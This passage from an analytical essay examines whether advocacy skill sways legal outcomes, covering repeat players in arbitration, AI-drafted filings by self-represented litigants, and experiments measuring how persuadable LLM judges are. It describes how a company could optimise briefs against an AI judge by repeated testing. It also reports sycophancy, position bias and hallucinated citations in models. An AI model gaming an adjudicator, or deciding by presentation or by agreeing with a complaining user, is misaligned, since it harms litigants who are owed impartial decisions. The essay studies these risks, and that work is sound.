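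Settlement can also hide a real advantage. Wheeler and colleagues describe an argument that each side should win about half of the cases that go to court, because only close cases get that far. If everyone knows that an insurer has excellent lawyers, its opponents will accept less money to avoid facing them. The lawyers' skill then reduces what the insurer pays in settlements but may not raise its win rate.

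In *A Classic at 25* (1999), Richard Lempert argued that after 25 years of research on Galanter's essay, nobody had shown that repeat playing was important in litigation, and it was unclear whether the "haves" come out ahead there. The second claim is hard to reconcile with the federal government's record in the courts of appeals, but the "haves" don't come out ahead in every court. Songer and colleagues cite earlier work finding that poor individuals had a net advantage over state governments in the US Supreme Court, and that individuals did better than businesses and governments in the Philippine Supreme Court. Lempert's first claim seems right about these studies, because we can't tell from a gap in win rates which of Galanter's nine advantages produced it.

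### Advocates who know the court

A first-time party can hire a lawyer who has argued before the same court many times, so researchers can separate the effect of the lawyer's experience from the effect of the party's. The US Supreme Court is a good place to study this because a small group of specialist lawyers argues many of its cases.

In a 1995 study, Kevin McGuire compared lawyers' experience at the US Supreme Court, using cases from the late 1970s and early 1980s. In cases that didn't involve the federal government's own lawyers, petitioners (the side asking the Court to overturn a decision) won about 65% of the time. They won about 74% of the time when their lawyer had more Supreme Court experience than the opponent's, after McGuire accounted for who the parties were and the ideology of the position they took. Their odds of winning were then about 1.5 times as high.

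The Solicitor General's office, which represents the federal government in this court, has the most experienced lawyers. McGuire concluded that they lost their usual advantage when they faced equally experienced opponents. This suggests that much of the government's success there came from its lawyers' experience.

Figures that Galanter quotes from the political scientist Robert Scigliano also suggest that choosing cases isn't the whole explanation. The Solicitor General allowed the government to appeal only about a tenth of the cases it could have appealed, while its opponents appealed nearly half of theirs. But in the mid-1960s the government also won 56% of the cases that its opponents had chosen to bring to the Supreme Court, when respondents in general won only about a third. Scigliano attributed its success to agreement with the Court's views, the office's expertise and the trust it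 had earned. Justices and their clerks were commonly said to turn to the government's brief to find the key issues in a complicated case quickly.

Simple comparisons of veterans and first-timers mislead because experienced lawyers more often act for the petitioner, who usually wins anyway, as the legal news site SCOTUSblog points out. In *Human Capital in Court*, Nelson and Epstein (2022) tried to make a fairer comparison by looking only at private lawyers who faced federal government lawyers and matching veterans with similar first-timers. The veterans did significantly and consistently better. But matching can't account for differences that researchers don't observe. Veterans may, for example, be better at spotting winnable cases.

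It's also unclear whether experience teaches lawyers how to find stronger legal reasons or what particular justices like to hear. Former Supreme Court clerks who return as advocates seem to benefit from knowing the justices personally, which suggests that at least some of the advantage comes from knowing what the justices like to hear.

### Choosing who decides

In arbitration, a private procedure that ends in a binding decision, the parties often help choose the decision-maker. Most consumers have never helped choose one, but the companies they face may have done so hundreds of times.

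*Arbitration with Uninformed Consumers* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2025) examines about 5,000 disputes between American investors and their financial advisers from 1998 to 2019. The industry's regulator draws up a random list of possible arbitrators, and each side can strike a limited number of names. The arbitrators most friendly to the industry were 50% more likely to get the case than those friendly to consumers. If both sides had known the arbitrators equally well, each would have struck those who favoured the other, leaving the ones in the middle. In cases where the whole list was available, firms were better than investors at striking the arbitrators they didn't want.

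The choice of arbitrator affects how much the investor gets. An arbitrator who was one standard deviation friendlier to the industry awarded 14 percentage points less of the amount claimed, or $33,600 less on the median claim of $240,000. Firms' advantage in choosing arbitrators grew with their experience of arbitration and shrank when the investor's lawyer specialised in it.

Arbitrators earn a fee only if the parties select them, so they also have a reason to lean towards the side that knows their record. Egan and colleagues fitted a model of this competition to the data and estimate that choosing arbitrators without input from either side would raise the average award by $60,000. They attribute about 60% of that difference to firms' skill at striking names and the rest to arbitrators leaning towards the industry to get work. Even a well-informed investor can't avoid the second effect,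 because it applies to every arbitrator on the list.

A firm can do all of this without arguing well, because it uses what it knows about arbitrators before anyone has made an argument. The same records might also help its lawyers tailor a brief to whichever arbitrator they get. That would be much closer to a skill effect, but the $60,000 estimate measures the effect of who decides the case.

### What carries over to an AI judge

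If one AI judge decided thousands of consumer disputes, the repeat player would lose some of its advantages. The company would have no clerk to befriend, and a judge that started every dispute afresh couldn't come to trust a lawyer because of past cases. Striking names from a list of arbitrators would be pointless, because every dispute would go to the same model.

Learning what the judge responds to would be much easier, though. A company with access to the model could run it on old case files with two versions of its standard brief and keep the one that won more often. The company would need about 390 decisions on each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in its win rate from 50% to 60%. A human court might take years to hear that many similar cases, but an AI judge could decide them all in a few hours at low cost.

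This is an inference from how such models work, not a finding about what litigants do. But Suttle and Lillis used essentially this method in their experiments.

A customer with a single claim could run the same test but would use the result only once, while the company could use it in thousands of disputes. A law firm or consumer group that handled many claims could reduce this advantage by reusing the result across them, much as specialist lawyers reduce firms' advantage in securities arbitration.

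The test would favour whatever sways the judge, which could be a strong legal point or just a tone of voice, and the company wouldn't need to know which. Training a model to win the judge's approval would automate the search.

The company could also test each new claim on the judge and settle those it was likely to lose. This would raise its win rate even if skilled argument had no effect on the judge.

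Companies might still get to choose the judge if it were an AI. They write the contracts that send consumer disputes to arbitration, and could test several AI judges before naming one in the contract. If the judge's provider earned a fee for each dispute, it would have much the same reason as a human arbitrator to favour the companies that bring it work.

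## Does AI drafting help people without lawyers win?

Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, people without lawyers have been able to get a professional-looking legal complaint in minutes. A chatbot can also explain procedure, but it can't attend a hearing, find a witness or negotiate with the other side's lawyer. The spread of chatbots is therefore a rough test of how much writing quality alone affects who wins. If self-represented litigants had been losing mainly because they wrote badly, they should have started to win more often.

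Two large studies of American federal courts found many more people suing without a lawyer, but little sign that they win more often.

### What changed in the federal courts

Cohen-Sasson studied about 2.8 million civil cases filed between fiscal years 2008 and 2025, excluding prisoners' petitions. Self-represented plaintiffs filed 11.33% of the cases before ChatGPT's release and 16.94% after it. Their share had been almost flat for years, then climbed by about three percentage points a year and reached 22.3% in the last quarter of the data. The share rose a lot in civil rights cases and hardly at all in intellectual property cases.

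The court records don't show who used a chatbot, so Cohen-Sasson scored 12,842 complaints by self-represented plaintiffs on three features common in AI prose: sentences of similar length, words that chatbots overuse, and a varied vocabulary. Complaints from before ChatGPT showed how often people write that way unaided. Among complaints not written on a court form, the share with a high score rose by 13.9 percentage points.

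The high-scoring complaints had a median of 6.0 legal citations per 1,000 words, compared with 4.4 for other complaints from the same period. But courts dismissed 61.1% of the high-scoring complaints and 53.6% of the others. The high-scoring cases were also more likely to end before the defendant answered (47.8% compared with 39.0%). When the court gave judgment for one side, plaintiffs won 6.4% of the high-scoring cases and 8.4% of the others.

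The difference in win rates means little, because only 47 high-scoring cases reached such a judgment. Plaintiffs won three of them, so the true win rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 17%. Even 17% is far below the roughly 50% win rate for plaintiffs when both sides have lawyers. AI drafting has therefore not brought these plaintiffs level with represented ones, although they may also have had weaker cases.

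The difference in dismissals is statistically clearer, but part of it may come from timing. The study could only count cases that had closed. AI-drafted complaints are mostly recent, and recent cases that have already closed must have ended quickly, often through early dismissal.

Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, dealt with this problem by comparing only cases that were filed at least 180 days before their data ended and closed within 180 days of filing. In more than 4.5 million cases going back to fiscal year 2005, they found much the same rise in self-representation, from an average of 23,210 cases a year to 41,490 in fiscal year 2025.

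The researchers ran 200 random complaints from each year between 2019 and 2026, including complaints by lawyers, through Pangram, a commercial detector of AI-written text. It flagged one of the 800 complaints from 2019 to 2022. The share flagged then rose from 1.0% in 2023 to 3.5% in 2024, 10.5% in 2025 and 18.0% in early 2026. Outcomes for self-represented litigants changed much less.

| How the case ended | Before AI | After AI |
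|---|---|---|
| Judge dismissed it | about 60% | 63% |
| The parties settled | about 20% | 23% |
| Self-represented side lost | 19% | 13% |
| Self-represented side won | under 1% | under 1% |

Shah and Levy read these figures as showing no marked change in case quality. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* objects that they give too little attention to the fall in losses and the rise in settlements. But a rise in dismissals, which are no better for most plaintiffs, offsets about half of the fall in losses. That leaves a three-point shift towards settlement.

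This shift could still matter, since bargaining was a large part of what lawyers did for tenants in the eviction trials. But the data don't show what anyone received in these settlements, and defendants may have settled because fighting had become more expensive rather than because they faced better arguments. The average self-represented case now produces 23.3 docket entries (filings, orders and other recorded events) in its first 180 days, up from 16.9.

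### Why similar outcomes don't show that writing is unimportant

Neither study measured clarity, so the unchanged outcomes don't establish that clear writing is no help. Cohen-Sasson counted citations, which can make a complaint harder to read. The best evidence that filings got clearer is the impression of people who read them. Judge Braswell, whose views appear in The Executive Brief's *AI is supercharging self-filed lawsuits, and courts are scrambling*, often finds arguments easier to follow when AI has helped with the draft, though some of these filings contain errors.

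The people suing have also changed. Suppose 100 people used to sue each year and 20 of them got something for it. Suppose chatbots then raise their success rate to 25%, but also bring in 79 new plaintiffs (about the growth that Shah and Levy found) whose weaker cases succeed 14% of the time. The overall success rate is still about 20%, even though better writing helped the original plaintiffs.

AI drafting may well have drawn in new filers, some with weak claims. Among the freely written complaints, 79.4% of the high-scoring ones came from people who hadn't appeared in the sample before, compared with 70.2% of the others. Cohen-Sasson suggests that the work of drafting used to put off some people with weak claims, and that chatbots may encourage them by agreeing with their view of the case. In an extreme example reported by The Decoder, self-represented filings in Vermont rose from about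 45 a year to over 1,100 in fiscal year 2024. Nearly all the growth came from petitions asking a court to make the US immigration service act. Such petitions may end quite differently from civil rights suits, however well people write them.

AI may not be the main reason for the rise in self-represented filings. Georgetown Law points to household debt and to federal agencies that have stopped enforcing the law on people's behalf. Jason Tashea of the National Center for State Courts notes in Law360 Pulse's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success* that these filings also rose by nearly 13% between 2007 and 2013, long before chatbots. But even if debt brought in the new plaintiffs, it is still hard to compare outcomes before and after the rise, because the mix of cases has changed.

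A before-and-after comparison also mixes people who used AI with people who didn't. Suppose chatbots wrote 15% of self-represented complaints and doubled those plaintiffs' chance of settling, from 20% to 40%. The overall settlement rate would rise only from 20% to 23%, the same rise that Shah and Levy found. The real benefit was probably smaller, but a doubling is consistent with their figures.

Comparing AI-drafted complaints with the rest would avoid this dilution if we could reliably tell which were which. Georgetown Law objects that the benchmark behind the detector Pangram included no legal text. Shah and Levy have good evidence that false alarms are rare, because the detector flagged only one of their 800 older complaints. Missed cases are a bigger worry, since a person can rewrite a chatbot's draft or use the chatbot only for research. Stanford researchers who tried to account for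 the peculiarities of legal language found signs of AI in more than a third of this year's civil lawsuits, excluding debt collection, in two California counties, according to KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* (2026).

Cohen-Sasson's cruder score probably flags some complaints written without a chatbot and misses some written with one. It flagged about 17.5% of the freely written complaints in closed cases, so if the net rise was 13.9 points, perhaps a fifth of the flagged complaints would have scored as high without a chatbot. Such errors tend to make results with and without a chatbot look more alike than they are, which could hide a benefit or a harm.

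AI drafting can also do enough damage to cancel out the benefit of clearer prose. *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026) reports that courts have dealt with more than 1,500 cases involving AI hallucinations, such as citations to decisions that don't exist. Nobody knows how often the tools make such mistakes in legal work. A lawyer for defendants told Law360 Pulse about a plaintiff who filed five or six very long amended complaints, apparently with AI's help. The court struck out most of them and then dismissed the case, though the lawyer thought the plaintiff would have recovered something if she'd had a lawyer.

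Judges may have grown less patient as well. According to Law360 Pulse, Patrick Schiltz, a federal judge in Minnesota, wrote when dismissing one suit that people can't hand in hundreds of pages and leave the judge to find what matters. Some courts also require people to disclose that they used AI. The Northern District of Texas requires this on a filing's first page, according to the R Street Institute. If judges read filings written with AI more suspiciously, better writing might not change outcomes.

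### Wording, facts and procedure

A federal complaint has to set out facts that make the claim plausible. A chatbot can easily add citations, but it can't include what the plaintiff's manager said unless the plaintiff mentions it. Cohen-Sasson offers this as one explanation for the results, and it fits Sandefur's view that much of lawyers' contribution is getting simple procedural steps right. It would also explain why so many of the high-scoring cases ended before the defendant answered.

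The court records can't confirm this. Most of the extra dismissals fall into a category called "other", which doesn't show whether the plaintiff left out a fact, chose the wrong court or argued badly. To find out, someone would have to read the judges' reasons.

Better wording may also help less with these judges than elsewhere. Federal judges must read self-represented filings charitably and often overlook technical defects. A judge who has already worked out what a muddled complaint means gains little from a tidier version. The modest results are consistent with presentation mattering little once a human judge makes this effort, but they are too weak to establish it. We also can't infer from them how an AI judge would treat the same two versions.

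### Would an AI judge level the field?

*Don't Kill the Baby! The Case for AI in Arbitration* (Broyde and Mei, 2024) is an early argument that AI can help "level the playing field" for people who lack legal training or write poorly. It also argues that parties should be free to choose an AI arbitrator by contract. Its best example is a small claim that an arbitrator decides on documents alone. A party who can't write has a serious handicap in such a case, and a drafting tool could remove much of it.

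If AI drafting helps the weaker writer more than the stronger one, it would bring the skill factor in the earlier odds model closer to 1, and the outcome would depend more on merit. Lawyers use these tools too, and Shah and Levy think the 23% rise in docket entries in cases with lawyers on both sides may reflect this. But a lawyer's brief was probably clear to begin with, so a layperson should gain more in clarity. The gain could be larger still if the judge is an AI that simply prefers AI-written text. Broyde and Mei themselves warn that AI-drafted documents may contain wrong references or generic arguments.

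Lou and Shin are more pessimistic. They argue that legal benchmarks use questions in which experts have already organized the relevant facts and removed the irrelevant ones, so good scores show how well a model reasons after someone has done much of a lawyer's work. They are writing about models that advise laypeople, but a model that decided cases from laypeople's own submissions would also have to work from facts that no expert has sorted.

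They match common faults in self-represented filings with research on what such faults do to language models:

- **Buried facts.** A survey of federal judges and court clerks found that self-represented litigants often hide the important facts in a long, badly ordered story. Liu and colleagues found that models use information best at the beginning or end of a long prompt and much less well in the middle.
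- **Missing facts.** Yang and colleagues found that leaving requirements out of a prompt could lower accuracy by up to 20 percentage points. A model should ask for what is missing or decline to answer, but Kirichenko and colleagues found that training models to reason made them 24% less likely to decline when they should.
- **Mistaken or vague legal ideas.** Dahl and colleagues found in 2024 that models gave false answers to questions about federal cases between 58% of the time (GPT-4) and 88% (Llama 2). Lou and Shin think it plausible that lay terms and popular misconceptions make this worse, but cite no direct test.
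- **Typing errors.** A 2023 study called *PromptRobust* found that small errors of spelling or grammar could reduce performance by roughly 20% to 33%.

Lou and Shin also ran a small test on 100 multiple-choice law exam questions. They added a typing error every two, three or four words, or put descriptions of beautiful scenery around the question or between its sentences. Three small OpenAI models generally did worse on the altered questions, though unevenly, and their ranking changed.

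Much of this evidence comes from older models, and few people make a typing error every other word. Current models probably handle misspellings and long documents much better. Missing facts seem more likely to remain a problem, because even a model that reads well can't recover a date that nobody wrote down.

In a dispute, mistakes of this kind would also mostly hurt the side that presents its case less clearly. An AI judge might overlook a fact in the middle of a tenant's rambling account but notice the landlord's best fact because a lawyer put it in the opening paragraph. The judge could then favour the better-presented case because it found more of the relevant facts there, even if the writing style itself had no effect.

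The two views conflict less than they seem to, because AI drafting could fix some of these faults before the judge saw them. A chatbot can correct the spelling and put a story in order, which would remove much of the tenant's disadvantage. But if facts were missing, it could make the problem worse by filling the gap with a confident guess. Much therefore depends on whether the tool asks the user for the missing facts. *In With the Old* (2026) describes an experiment with a model that does this after checking the user's draft against the legal requirements. A tool that asked the tenant in the earlier example for the date the landlord's notice arrived would be doing part of a lawyer's work. It would give the judge a better reason to decide for the tenant, as well as better prose.

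## Do AI judges decide legal disputes for the better advocate?

AI already drafts decisions in some real disputes. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association (AAA), a non-profit that runs private dispute resolution, opened an "AI Arbitrator" for construction cases. According to its announcement, *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025), the system learned from the association's own construction awards and from examples labelled by experts. The service now takes commercial cases too, according to the AAA's *AI Arbitrator* page. A case must have only two parties, both must agree to use the service, and documents alone must be enough to decide it. The AAA's *Release Notes* from July 2026 add that the service handles only claims for money and can't produce binding awards in California.

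Each side uploads a statement of its position, with evidence and legal authorities. The model summarises this material, and the parties can comment on the summaries. The model then analyses the main issues and drafts an award for a human arbitrator, who can change the draft before issuing it. The parties see neither the analysis nor the draft, so if one side's polished brief had swayed the draft, the other side couldn't point this out before the arbitrator issued the award.

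The system may not have handled many disputes yet. *The AI Arbitrator* (2026), by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, reports that the system had not produced its first award by March 2026. The AAA has since published early results in which construction cases finished 20% to 25% faster and cost at least 35% less, but it gives no figures on who won. How much work an arbitrator may leave to AI is also unsettled. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* reports a Canadian decision that set aside an award because of overreliance on AI.

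The AAA also has a Resolution Simulator, which uses the same AI reasoning to produce mock decisions, according to the law firm Dechert. The National Law Review describes it as a way for lawyers to find the strengths and weaknesses of their arguments before a real case. A company with many similar claims, like the frequent litigant in the earlier example, could presumably also use it to compare drafts of its standard brief.

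### How the experiment worked

Suttle and Lillis ran the most direct test of whether an AI judge favours the better advocate. They took 15 real appeals that had divided the judges, had models argue both sides, and asked an AI judge who should win. The advocates were GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 from OpenAI, Gemini 3 Pro from Google and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from Anthropic. Suttle and Lillis chose these models because early trials suggested that they differed in persuasiveness.

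Each advocate was told to make the strongest argument it could in at most 300 words while staying honest and faithful to the facts. For each case, it wrote five arguments per side without knowing what the real lawyers had argued, then five more per side after reading a summary of the lawyers' arguments. Each advocate wrote 300 arguments, for a total of 1,200.

The judge received a statement of the facts, the central legal question and one argument from each side. It was instructed to decide as a court in that country would, think step by step, and finish by naming the winning party.

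The 20 judges came in ten pairs. Each pair was either one model at two reasoning settings or two closely related models, one of which reasons more before answering. All the judges received the same randomly drawn match-ups, for a total of 24,000 trials. Suttle and Lillis discarded 35 trials because a small model had not clearly named a winner.

### How much the advocate mattered

Every judge was persuadable to some extent. Averaged over the six possible pairs of advocates, the more successful advocate in a pair won between 58% and 70% of the time, depending on the judge, which corresponds to a persuadability of 0.08 to 0.20. Chance alone would give about 0.04, so the effect was fairly small for the least persuadable judges.

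The gap between the strongest and weakest advocates, usually GPT-5.1 and GPT-4o, was much larger. The score for this match-up ranged from 0.13 to 0.41, meaning the strongest advocate won 63% of the time before the least persuadable judge and 91% before the most persuadable.

Suppose a party would have a 75% chance of winning if the advocates were equally good. Under the odds model from earlier, if it had the weakest advocate and its opponent had the strongest, its chance would fall to about 64% before the least persuadable judge and about 24% before the most persuadable.

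The table shows eight of the 20 judges. Its first two columns of figures come from trials in which the advocates hadn't seen the real lawyers' arguments. The last two come from follow-up tests described below.

| Judge | More successful advocate wins, average of all pairs | Strongest advocate beats weakest | Decision changes when the order is reversed | Judge switches after one opposing argument |
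|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, more reasoning | 60% | 73% | 18% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, more reasoning* | 61% | 67% | 11% | 7% |
| GPT-5.1, more reasoning | 61% | 72% | 17% | 17% |
| DeepSeek 3.1, no reasoning | 69% | 90% | 16% | 76% |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning | 70% | 82% | 26% | 93% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, reasoning | 67% | 82% | 22% | 44% |
| Magistral Small, reasoning | 61% | 72% | 38% | 86% |
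| GPT-5 nano, minimal reasoning | 59% | 63% | 58% | 82% |

*The follow-up tests used Gemini 3.1 Pro, because Gemini 3 Pro was no longer available.

The large commercial models (the first three in the table) were among the less persuadable. Across all their settings, the strongest advocate beat the weakest 66% to 79% of the time, compared with 83% to 91% for DeepSeek's two models. Within each commercial family, the large model was usually less persuadable than the small one. But GPT-5 nano, a small model, had the lowest average when it did minimal reasoning, and the smaller Qwen3 model was less persuadable than the larger one.

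The evidence on reasoning is just as mixed. The large commercial models were less persuadable with more reasoning in five of six comparisons, but the smaller models were often more persuadable. Only one of these differences was statistically significant, so the results provide little evidence that extra reasoning protects a judge from a skilled advocate.

The merits still mattered a good deal. The large commercial models significantly favoured one party in 11 to 13 of the 15 cases, regardless of which advocates argued them. GPT-5 nano with minimal reasoning did so in only eight cases, and in six when the advocates had read the real arguments. Suttle and Lillis acknowledge that some of these preferences may come from the order of the parties, which they tested separately.

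### Reversing the order

Suttle and Lillis ran their reversed-order check on the match-ups between GPT-4o and GPT-5.1. The judges changed between 11% and 58% of their decisions.

At least seven of the 20 judges had a significant position bias. Most of these favoured the side that came second. Mistral Small had the strongest bias, choosing the first side only 35% of the time. Other judges changed many decisions without consistently favouring either position.

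Some of these reversals would have happened anyway, because a model can answer the same question differently on different runs. To measure this variation, Suttle and Lillis asked each judge to decide the cases repeatedly without any arguments, and recorded how often it gave its most common answer. They concluded that reversing the order nearly always caused substantially more variation than repetition did.

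Their comparison somewhat overstates the effect of order. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave its most common answer 92% of the time. Two runs can disagree if either departs from that answer, so repetition alone would change between 8% and 15% of its decisions. Reversing the order changed 11%, which is within that range, so order may not have affected this judge at all. Order does appear to have affected Claude Sonnet 4.5, which gave its most common answer 97% of the time. Repetition alone should change at most about 6% of its decisions, but reversing the order changed 18%.

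At the other extreme, the 58% for GPT-5 nano with minimal reasoning is about what coin tosses would produce. Its low persuadability score therefore seems much less likely to reflect independent judgment.

### When a low score means a weak judge

The one-sided test shows this more clearly. Suttle and Lillis had each judge decide a case without any arguments, then gave the judge an argument by GPT-5.1 for the opposite outcome.

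The large commercial models switched in 7% to 19% of trials. GPT-5 nano with minimal reasoning switched in 82%, Magistral Small in 86% and Mistral Small in 75%. When given both sides' arguments, these three small models had seemed about as consistent as the large ones, or more so.

In the table, the more successful advocate won 61% of the time on average with either GPT-5.1 or Magistral Small as judge, and the strongest beat the weakest 72% of the time. But Magistral was swayed by a single opposing argument five times as often as GPT-5.1, and reversing the order changed more than twice as many of its decisions. Suttle and Lillis infer that such small models struggle to tell which of two competing arguments is better, so their choices are partly random.

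It is therefore risky to choose an AI judge by its persuadability score alone. An organisation that picked the judge with the lowest score would get GPT-5 nano with minimal reasoning, which is probably the worst judge of the 20.

DeepSeek and the larger Qwen3 model failed in another way. They accepted most one-sided arguments, but when given both sides, they distinguished the arguments well enough to favour the stronger advocate heavily. A better ability to compare arguments can therefore raise the score, at least until the judge also has its own views to weigh against those arguments.

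Suttle and Lillis also ran the one-sided test as a conversation in which the judge could see its own earlier decision. They expected this to make the judge more likely to stand by that decision, and it did for the OpenAI models, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 became less likely to. With more reasoning, it switched in 55% of trials when a user challenged its earlier answer, but in 11% when it was given the same kind of argument afresh. Suttle and Lillis attribute this to sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user, which comes from training models to be helpful. They think a two-sided dispute largely removes the problem, because there is no single user for the judge to agree with. But the problem might return if a party could go back to the judge and complain about a draft decision.

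### Did better points or better presentation win?

Suttle and Lillis tried several ways to find out what made the stronger advocates more persuasive. None of these methods cleanly separates the effect of the advocates' points from the effect of their presentation, but together they give some idea of how much each contributed.

Giving every advocate the real lawyers' arguments hardly helped the weaker ones catch up. The more successful advocate's average win rate across the 20 judges fell from 63.7% to 63.1%. Persuadability fell for about two-thirds of the judges, but none of the changes was statistically significant.

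In a sharper test, Suttle and Lillis had two copies of the same model argue against each other, one of which had read the real arguments. They ran the test with GPT-4o and GPT-5.1, using four judges for each. The copy that had read the arguments won more often in all eight pairings of model and judge.

All eight results favored the informed copy, which would be very unlikely by chance if the results were independent. But they draw on arguments by only two advocates, so the evidence is weaker than it looks. The effects were also small. The informed copy of GPT-4o won about 61% of the time on average, and the informed copy of GPT-5.1 about 54%. Only one of the eight results was significant by itself.

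The 61% roughly measures how much it helps to know the real lawyers' arguments. Before the same four judges, the strongest advocate beat the weakest about 80% of the time. Reading the real arguments gave GPT-4o an advantage of about 75 Elo points, while the gap between the strongest and weakest advocates was about 240. So the arguments in the summary seem to account for less than a third of that gap.

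We can't attribute all of the rest to prose style, because GPT-5.1 may have found points that the summary left out or made better use of the ones it contained. An advocate with only 300 words also has to decide which point to put first and which to drop. That takes legal judgement, even though it adds no fact or rule that the other advocate lacked.

### Which arguments the judges preferred

The number of arguments can't explain why GPT-5.1 did so well. It averaged 3.8 separate arguments per submission, compared with 3.7 for GPT-4o and 4.3 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which made the most. Among the judges, all four Qwen set-ups significantly favoured the side with more arguments, while Gemini 3 Pro significantly favoured the side with fewer.

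The kind of argument may matter more. Suttle and Lillis sorted arguments into four types: the text of the law, its purpose, its fit with the wider legal system, and precedent. Submissions that relied mainly on the text did best. GPT-5.1 did this in 35% of its submissions. GPT-4o did so in only 14%, and relied mainly on purpose in two-thirds.

Suttle and Lillis warn that advocates may argue from a law's purpose when they have nothing better, in which case a weak position would explain both the choice of argument and the loss. That could well explain the overall pattern, but not why GPT-5.1 and GPT-4o chose different arguments, since both argued the same sides of the same cases. GPT-5.1 may have won partly by choosing better legal grounds. However, the argument labels are rough, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 assigned them and its choice of the main argument matched the researchers' reference labels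 only half the time.

The differences between countries are also some evidence that legal content mattered. Suttle and Lillis assumed that the models know American law best and Irish law least. A judge that knows the law should be better at recognising a good legal argument, while a judge that responds only to style should be about equally persuadable in every country. In 34 of 40 comparisons, the judge was less persuadable in the Irish cases than in the American ones. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge, the more successful advocate won about 70% of the time in American cases and 57% in Irish ones. The Irish figure is about what chance would give with so few trials.

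But there were only five cases from each country. If the Irish cases happened to favour one party more clearly, the advocates would have made less difference there regardless of what the judge knew about Irish law. Only 13 of the 40 judge-and-condition combinations showed statistically significant variation between the countries, so this is weak evidence.

### What two law graduates thought

Two law graduates read 180 pairs of arguments and chose the argument in each pair that they thought was more likely to persuade a judge. Both arguments in a pair were for the same side of the same case. The graduates agreed on only 100 pairs, compared with the roughly 90 expected if they had chosen at random.

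Both graduates rated GPT-5.1 highest, as the AI judges did. The AI judges consistently found GPT-4o the least persuasive, but both graduates rated one of the other advocates lower. One graduate preferred GPT-4o's arguments in 44% of comparisons and the other in 49%. Suttle and Lillis conclude that the AI judges respond to at least some features that the graduates didn't consider important.

That is plausible, but the two readers barely agreed with each other, so their judgments are a poor standard. Each advocate appeared in only 90 comparisons per reader, so a rating of 44% could reflect a true preference anywhere from 34% to 55%. The graduates also compared two arguments for the same side, while the AI judges weighed arguments for opposite sides. The result doesn't show whether the AI judges noticed real legal weaknesses that the graduates missed or preferred a writing style with no legal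 value.

### Would the results hold in real disputes?

Suttle and Lillis chose hard cases, where an advocate's skill changes more outcomes, so their results probably overstate how much advocates matter in ordinary disputes. Many small construction claims are presumably easier to decide than an appeal that split a supreme court.

On the other hand, the advocates had no control over the facts, because every judge received the same statement of facts, which OpenAI's o1 model had prepared from the opinions in the case. The AAA's system has to work from what the parties submit, so a better advocate can also choose the documents and emphasize the helpful ones. Skill could therefore matter more than it did in the experiment. Choosing and emphasizing evidence is also closer to what lawyers did for tenants in the housing trials.

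The summaries may also have favored the side that won in court. A court's opinion usually presents the facts in a way that supports its conclusion, and a summary may keep some of that slant even when the model has also read the dissent. This would make the cases look more one-sided than they did to the original judges, and so reduce the advocate's effect.

The judges may also have favoured advocates related to them, since models can favour writing like their own. Three of the four advocates came from the same model families as some of the judges, and the fourth, GPT-4o, came from OpenAI, which also made the judge GPT-5.1. GPT-5.1 might also have judged its own arguments too leniently. This bias doesn't seem to explain the main result, because the strongest and weakest advocates were both OpenAI models, and the gap between them was widest with the judges from DeepSeek, a different company.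 It could still have affected particular judges' scores.

The 24,000 trials also cover only 15 cases. They measure precisely how these judges treated those cases, but another 15 appeals might give noticeably different scores.

### Other experiments

Few other experiments vary the skill of a party's lawyer. *Judge AI* (2026), for instance, compares a model's decisions with human judges' but does not vary the lawyers.

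*ASP2LJ* (2025) describes a system in which lawyer models practice against each other to learn to present cases to a judge model more clearly and completely. It cites three earlier studies in which lawyers' arguments made a judge model better at predicting the real court's decision. So argument can help an AI judge as well as mislead it. But this research examines whether advocacy helps the judge overall, and does not measure what happens when one side has a much better advocate.

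*When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (Wu, 2026) tested pleas by defendants rather than arguments by lawyers. GPT-5.4 invented 500 disputed criminal cases, and 20 models played jurors with different backgrounds and political views. Each juror decided a case with and without an emotional courtroom statement of about 15 sentences from the defendant. The statement left 68% to 86% of decisions unchanged, depending on the model. It made 15 of the 20 models harsher on average.

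Some jurors treated remorse as an admission of guilt, and others found the statement inconsistent with the evidence, so an emotional appeal doesn't reliably persuade these models. A good lawyer would also know when to advise a client to say nothing, but this experiment didn't allow that. Because the models were playing characters, their reactions may partly reflect predictions of how such a juror would react.

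In *LLMs on Trial*, Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025) asked 16 models to sentence defendants in real Chinese criminal cases, then changed details that should make no legal difference. The 65 kinds of detail included personal characteristics of the defendant, the judge and the defence lawyer, so the lawyer's identity could vary while the argument stayed the same. With randomness set to its minimum, 14 of the 15 models tested showed significant bias overall. Details about the procedure and the people running it caused slightly more bias than details about the crime and the defendant.

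These totals don't isolate the effect of the defence lawyer, but researchers could use the same method to test Sandefur's idea that a lawyer's presence alone acts as an endorsement. If an AI judge gave a lighter sentence because the file named a well-known lawyer, that lawyer would have changed the outcome without arguing.

### Does dependence on the advocate mean error?

Suttle and Lillis had no agreed answers to check their judges' decisions against. But if each dispute has one right answer, even an unknown one, the persuadability score sets a minimum for how often the judge is wrong.

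When Claude Sonnet 4.5 with more reasoning was the judge, the strongest advocate beat the weakest 73% of the time. At that rate, if these two advocates argued 100 disputes, then swapped sides and argued them all again, the stronger one would win about 146 of the 200 rounds. To do that, it would have to win both rounds in at least 46 disputes.

In each of those 46 disputes, the party that won the first round lost the second, although the facts and law were the same. If each dispute has a right answer, one of the two decisions must be wrong. That makes at least 46 wrong decisions out of 200, or 23%, which equals the judge's persuadability score of 0.23 for this pair. For DeepSeek without reasoning, the minimum error rate is about 40%. The true error rates could be higher, because a judge can also be wrong in ways that don't depend on the advocate.

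These minimums apply only to hard cases with very unequal advocates. They also don't show that presentation caused the errors, since a judge might decide wrongly because the weaker advocate left out a crucial point.

If the law really leaves both answers open, none of these decisions is a mistake. But in nearly half of the disputes before Claude, the winner would still depend on which party had the better advocate. Suttle and Lillis say that how much dependence is too much is a political question, and that it is partly about how a justice system should treat people who are less able to argue for themselves.

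## Do style and persuasive wording raise the grade of a wrong or unchanged answer?

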